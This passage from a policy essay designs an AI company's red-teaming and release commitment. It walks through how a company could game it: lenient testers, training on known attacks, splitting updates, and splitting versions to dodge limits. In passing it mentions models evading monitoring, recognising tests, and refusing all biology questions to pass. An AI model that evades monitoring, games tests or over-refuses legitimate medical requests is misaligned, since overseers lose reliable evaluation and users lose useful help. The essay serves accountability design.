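|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Always, in the end | 14% | 5% |
| 300 hours | Always, in the end | 75% | 60% |
| 1,000 hours | Always, in the end | 98% | 96% |

With 400 hours and three attempts, the rule stops most weak systems and lets most strong ones through. It does little better than chance on systems in between.

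### Making the shortcuts expensive

The people best placed to list the shortcuts are the engineers and managers who would feel tempted to use them.

| Shortcut under the old pledge | What makes it more expensive |
|---|---|
| Reword old tests until there are 50 | Group equivalent tests and score each group by its worst result |
| Hire cheap, unskilled testers | Make each team break an older model with a known weakness first |
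| Test an early or specially tuned version | Compare a digital fingerprint of the tested files with the released ones |
| Train the model on the tests | Keep the tests private and plant marked text in them |
| Publish only the clean test campaigns | Register every campaign before it starts |
| Call the release "minor" | Add up all the changes since the last full test |

The remedy for rewording comes from research on social media. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider regulators who judge a platform by a harm score. An automated detector may rate one wording of a hateful post as much less harmful than another, so the platform can improve its score by showing people the lower-rated wording. They propose grouping posts that mean the same thing and giving each post the highest harm rating in its group.

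Suppose every harmful group then has a rating of at least 0.85, and a platform passes if the average rating of what it shows is at most 0.20. Harmful posts can make up at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24 per cent, of what people see. If the platform could use wordings rated as low as 0.10, the same calculation would give a limit of 200 per cent, so a pass would guarantee nothing. Similarly, ten wordings of one jailbreak would form a single group, and the model would fail the group if any of them worked. Someone still has to decide which tests are equivalent. Burnat and Davidson's proof does not cover a platform that invents new variants or bargains over the groups, and an AI company might well try both.

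Brundage and colleagues call the marked text canary data. If a later model can reproduce it, the company has probably trained on the tests. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers publish hashes of their key files, and the same method would show whether the company released the model the testers saw.

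### Checkers, consequences and changes

The company should not choose its own testers or pay them directly. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pool money in a common assessment fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund, but that somebody outside the industry should control the payments. The testers also need more access than a customer gets. At the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, auditors can remove every safeguard, see samples of the training and testing logs, and interview staff.

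The result must then have a consequence. In the sample, a failure in any area blocks the release, and a company that releases the model anyway loses the first 90 days of revenue from it. If breaking the rule brings in an extra 30 days of sales, the deterrence condition holds as long as the chance of detection is above one in three. Under the revision rule, the company can tighten the commitment freely but needs outside approval to loosen it.

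### The finished text

All the numbers below are illustrative. They show how the parts fit together and are not recommended levels.

1. We claim that a person without specialist training cannot use this model, as released, to get much closer to making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure, and that the model does not evade our monitoring.
2. This commitment covers every model that more than 1,000 people outside the company can use, and every model that we let work unsupervised inside it.
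3. Outside testers will score the model's ability in each of the three areas from 0 to 100, with its safeguards off. Unless they can rule out a true score of 50 or more, we will treat the model as dangerous in that area.
4. Where we treat the model as dangerous, two teams of testers must share 400 hours of work on the final version without causing a serious failure. A failure ends the attempt. After three failed attempts in an area, we will wait 60 days before trying again.
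5. An independent panel will draw the two teams by lot for each model, and a common fund will pay them. Each team must first break an older model with a known weakness within 10 hours. The teams will have access to the model with and without safeguards, to our test logs and to our staff. They may spend another 100 hours on any other risk they choose.
6. The model passes in an area if the testers rule out a dangerous ability or the safeguards last the full 400 hours. We will release the model, or let it work unsupervised, only if it passes in all three areas. A missing result counts as a failure.
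7. We will repeat the full test every six months, whenever we loosen a safeguard, and once updates have together raised any ability score by 5 points. We will measure the updates ourselves. The testers will repeat a fifth of these measurements, which they will choose by lot after we report them.
8. On the day of release, the testers will publish the result for each area, including failed attempts, and describe any evidence we asked them to leave out. If we release a model in breach of this commitment, we will pay its first 90 days of revenue into the fund.
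9. We may tighten this commitment at any time. Nobody may loosen it for six months. After that, a looser version needs the panel's approval before testing starts, and we will publish results under both versions.

A model that is dangerous in all three areas needs at least 1,200 hours of testing, not much more than the 1,000 in the original pledge.

### Averages and minimum scores

Clause 6 requires each score to pass separately, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose the safeguards score 90 out of 100 for weapons, 90 for cyberattacks and 10 for monitoring. The average is 63, which would pass a bar of 60, but the model fails because its monitoring score is below the bar. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) recommends this kind of gating as a defence against gaming, so that high accuracy cannot compensate for poor human control.

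A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, penalises low scores more than an ordinary average does. It gives 43 here, a clear failure. But scores of 90, 90 and 30 would give 62 and pass, so high scores in two areas can still offset a low score in the third, though they have to be higher than under an ordinary average.

The right way to combine indicators depends on how the things they measure relate to one another.

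| Relationship | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes to disaster | Use the worst score | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Either protection is enough | Use the better score | Lack of ability or strong safeguards |
| An attacker must get past every layer | Multiply the chances of getting through | A filter, then account monitoring |
| Repeated measurements of one thing | Average | Three experts marking the same answer |

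Averaging is acceptable in the last case because the experts' errors go in both directions and partly cancel out. Errors in ability tests don't cancel out this way, because weak elicitation nearly always makes the score too low. Averaging is also fine when it describes an industry's progress and no release depends on it, or when the parts share a unit, such as dollars lost to different kinds of fraud.

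How many attacks get through layered safeguards depends on whether the layers fail independently. If a filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and monitoring misses 20 per cent, only 2 per cent get past both when their failures are independent. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past monitoring, 10 per cent get past both.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats it as unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. In their frameworks, companies mostly judge risks one at a time and don't say how to combine them. Other industries sometimes accept a risk if the operator has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. That is reasonable for a factory that can prevent more injuries by fixing one machine than another, but it works badly when an attacker can choose the weakest area, as with the first two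 areas in the sample.

Requiring a model to pass in every area makes it more likely that a model with good safeguards will be blocked, because it can fail any test by chance. A model that is dangerous in all three areas, but whose safeguards last 1,000 hours on average, passes each test 96 per cent of the time and all three about 90 per cent of the time. With ten areas, it would pass all ten only 69 per cent of the time. The list of areas that can block a release should therefore be short, with other indicators published alongside it.

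### Attacking the new text

Suppose a rival will launch in three weeks and the company's model has just failed the cyberattack test for the second time. The managers will not lie, but they want the model to pass.

The company could try to get lenient testers. The panel draws the two teams by lot, but the company can lobby over which teams are on the list. Suppose four of the ten teams listed never report a failure, and the model's safeguards last only 100 hours on average. If the company chose both teams, the model would always pass. If a single random draw sets the teams for all three attempts, the model passes about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if every team were strict. Making each team work the full 400 hours would reduce the 34 per cent to 16, at twice the cost. The qualifying test in clause 5 does not help much, because it measures skill, and a skilled tester who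 hopes for a job at the company can still be lenient.

Training towards known tests is harder to prevent. The engineers have learned from the two failed attempts which attacks worked, so they can block those attacks and close variants without fixing the underlying weakness. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, retain or train on test material without the auditor's consent. That protects the tests, but the company cannot fix a failure it knows nothing about.

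It is safer for the panel to keep the same teams for every attempt and require them to use new methods. Drawing new teams each time would also expose the model to unfamiliar attacks, but it would give the company three chances of drawing lenient testers instead of one, and the weak model would then pass 51 per cent of the time.

The company could also split a release into small updates. If "major" meant a gain of 5 points, six updates of 4 points each would add 24 points without a full test. Clause 7 adds the gains together, so the second update triggers a full test. The managers might then measure carelessly and report a gain of 2 points per update instead of 4, which would delay the test until after the third update, when the true gain was 12. Clause 7 therefore uses a lottery to select measurements for the testers to repeat. If each measurement has a one in five chance of selection, the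 testers have a 49 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the three. The lottery follows a proposal in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* to choose at random which research claims outsiders reproduce.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses gradual change with lighter tests at "trigger points". Companies can define these by time, computing power, stage of development, or the number of users and tools a model has. Clause 7 omits new tools, which is a mistake because a chatbot that gains access to a laboratory's ordering system may become more dangerous even if its ability score stays the same.

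Clause 2 also has a loophole. The company could give ten large customers a separate version each, with 900 users per version, so 9,000 people would have the model but no version would reach the limit of 1,000. Brundage and colleagues warn about a related problem, in which an audit clears a company's best-known product and misses riskier versions elsewhere. The clause needs the words "counting all its versions together".

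The easiest remaining route to hollow compliance is probably a risk outside the three areas. The testers might use their 100 free hours to show that the model is excellent at large-scale fraud, but the company would only have to publish the finding. The panel, rather than the company, should therefore control the list of areas and be able to add one between releases, although it cannot add a risk that nobody has thought of.

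### Comparison with published guidance

In a note on lessons from their case studies, Fukuda-Parr and colleagues argue that what makes a target good depends on its purpose. A target meant to win public support should be simple, memorable and ambitious. One meant for monitoring should be concrete and realistic. One meant for accountability should measure effort and institutions as well as outcomes, and break the results down by group. A plan for spending money needs broad coverage.

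The sample works well for monitoring and accountability because it gives a separate result for each area, and clauses 3 and 4 require new measurements instead of relying on whatever data the company already has. Few people will remember nine clauses, so it makes a poor slogan. The company could summarise it as "no release until independent testers have failed for 400 hours in every dangerous area", provided that nobody treats the summary as a complete safety plan, the way governments treated the Millennium Development Goals as a complete development plan.

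Fukuda-Parr and colleagues also want indicators that avoid "perverse secondary effects", and the sample commitment has a serious gap here. A company could last 400 hours by making its model refuse every question about biology. This would reduce the risk, so it would not be hollow compliance, but medical researchers would lose a useful tool. The preamble to the European Commission's Code likewise favours safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting medical uses. The company should therefore publish how often the model refuses legitimate requests from a fixed set.

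Manheim's process for designing metrics would have caught this earlier. The designers first work to understand the system, including who will be affected, and then identify the goals. Next, they decide which qualities matter most, such as low cost, speed, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption. They think of possible metrics only after that, then imagine how the chosen ones could fail and plan to review them regularly. The seven steps used here start with the risk claim and don't include checking who else the pledge affects.

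Manheim also warns that a limit can become a target. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines had a reason to schedule crews close to the cap. AI companies may likewise build safeguards that last only 400 hours. Clause 8 reduces this problem slightly, because a company that passes on its first attempt will look better than one that needs three. Raising the requirement as models become more capable would help more.

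### Cost to small developers

At an invented rate of $250 an hour, 1,200 hours of testing would cost $300,000, and the access in clause 5 would add to that. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at their first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at their second level $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would take 0.01 per cent of the annual budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, and 20 per cent for one that spends $5 million.

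Much of this cost depends on the model. A small developer whose model is clearly harmless pays for the ability tests and skips the 400 hours. The European Commission similarly limits the safety chapter of its Code to the few providers of the most advanced models, and the Code allows simpler procedures for small firms. The common fund could also charge companies according to their revenue. An exemption based on company size alone would be a mistake, because a dangerous model from a 20-person company can do as much harm as one from a 5,000-person company.

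Ordering the tests well can also save money. According to AISI, France's national AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to consider first which results would matter to a decision. If a tester breaks the safeguards in ten minutes, the company can fix them before anyone pays for the remaining 400 hours of testing.

### Secret tests and public accountability

Private tests are harder to train on, but the public cannot judge a test it has never seen. Manheim adds that secrecy makes a metric seem unfair, and that the metric becomes less secret with use as people work out what the testers are looking for.

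A compromise is to keep each test secret for a limited time. The testers could divide the tests into thirds and publish a separate hash of each third before they start. Every six months, they could replace one third and publish the old tests, which anyone could check against the earlier hash. A company could train on the old tests, but they would no longer count. Some biology questions are too dangerous ever to publish, so a regulator would have to inspect those. Canada's AI safety institute similarly recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive data and jailbreaks.

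The description of missing evidence in clause 8 follows a recent table that METR published when Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment of the company. The table listed the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR noted that some removals were hard to describe without revealing the secret information. Such a table shows readers how much they still have to take on trust from the testers.

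### False precision

The 400-hour requirement is less scientific than it sounds, because real attackers may be faster than the testers. The ability threshold of 50 is even less certain, because it doesn't correspond to any natural unit of danger. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

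This is a good reason for the testers to publish ranges instead of a single "risk score", but it is a weaker objection to using a number in a decision rule. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour lets drivers and police agree on whether a driver broke the rule, even though 29 is not always safe and 31 is not always dangerous. The 400 hours should do the same for a company and its critics, who would otherwise argue about whether the testing had been "extensive".

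### Would a written argument be better?

Some safety engineers would start from a safety case instead of a number. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them.

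The main advantage of a safety case is that it requires the company to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion. Under the sample commitment, a company could pass every test without anyone asking whether 400 hours was enough for a new kind of model. A safety case also adapts more easily to risks that the rule writers didn't foresee. For this reason, Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards.

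They also criticise most of the safety cases that researchers have sketched for advanced AI for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design, construction and use, not just by whether it crashed in tests. The sample commitment has the same weakness as those safety cases, since nearly all its tests come after training.

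Reviewers can challenge each claim in a written argument separately. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of misaligned models, for example, makes eight main claims, many with supporting claims, and lists four limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument in May, it could identify the steps that failed and recommend better surveys, which would have been much harder with only a score.

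But a written argument has no obvious point at which it fails. METR found the evidence in that earlier argument inadequate, yet no rule required Anthropic to act on that finding. Long arguments can also seem stronger than they are. If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is only 66 per cent. Anthropic's argument is stronger than this calculation suggests because some of its claims describe backup protections, but few readers could calculate how much stronger.

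Hollow compliance is possible here too. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that only approve a decision somebody has already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks from the start of development. That answers the objection to the method, but a company in a hurry can still write the argument last.

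The two approaches work best together. The company would write an argument for why 400 hours in these three areas supports the claim in clause 1, and list the assumptions it depends on, including that the testers are about as good as real attackers. If someone then published a program that found jailbreaks ten times as fast as the testers, anyone reading the argument could see that this assumption had failed and that 400 hours no longer supported the claim. The panel could then require the testers to use the program, or raise the number of hours. Until it did, the 400-hour requirement would still apply, and the company could not use a more persuasive argument to make up for a failed test.
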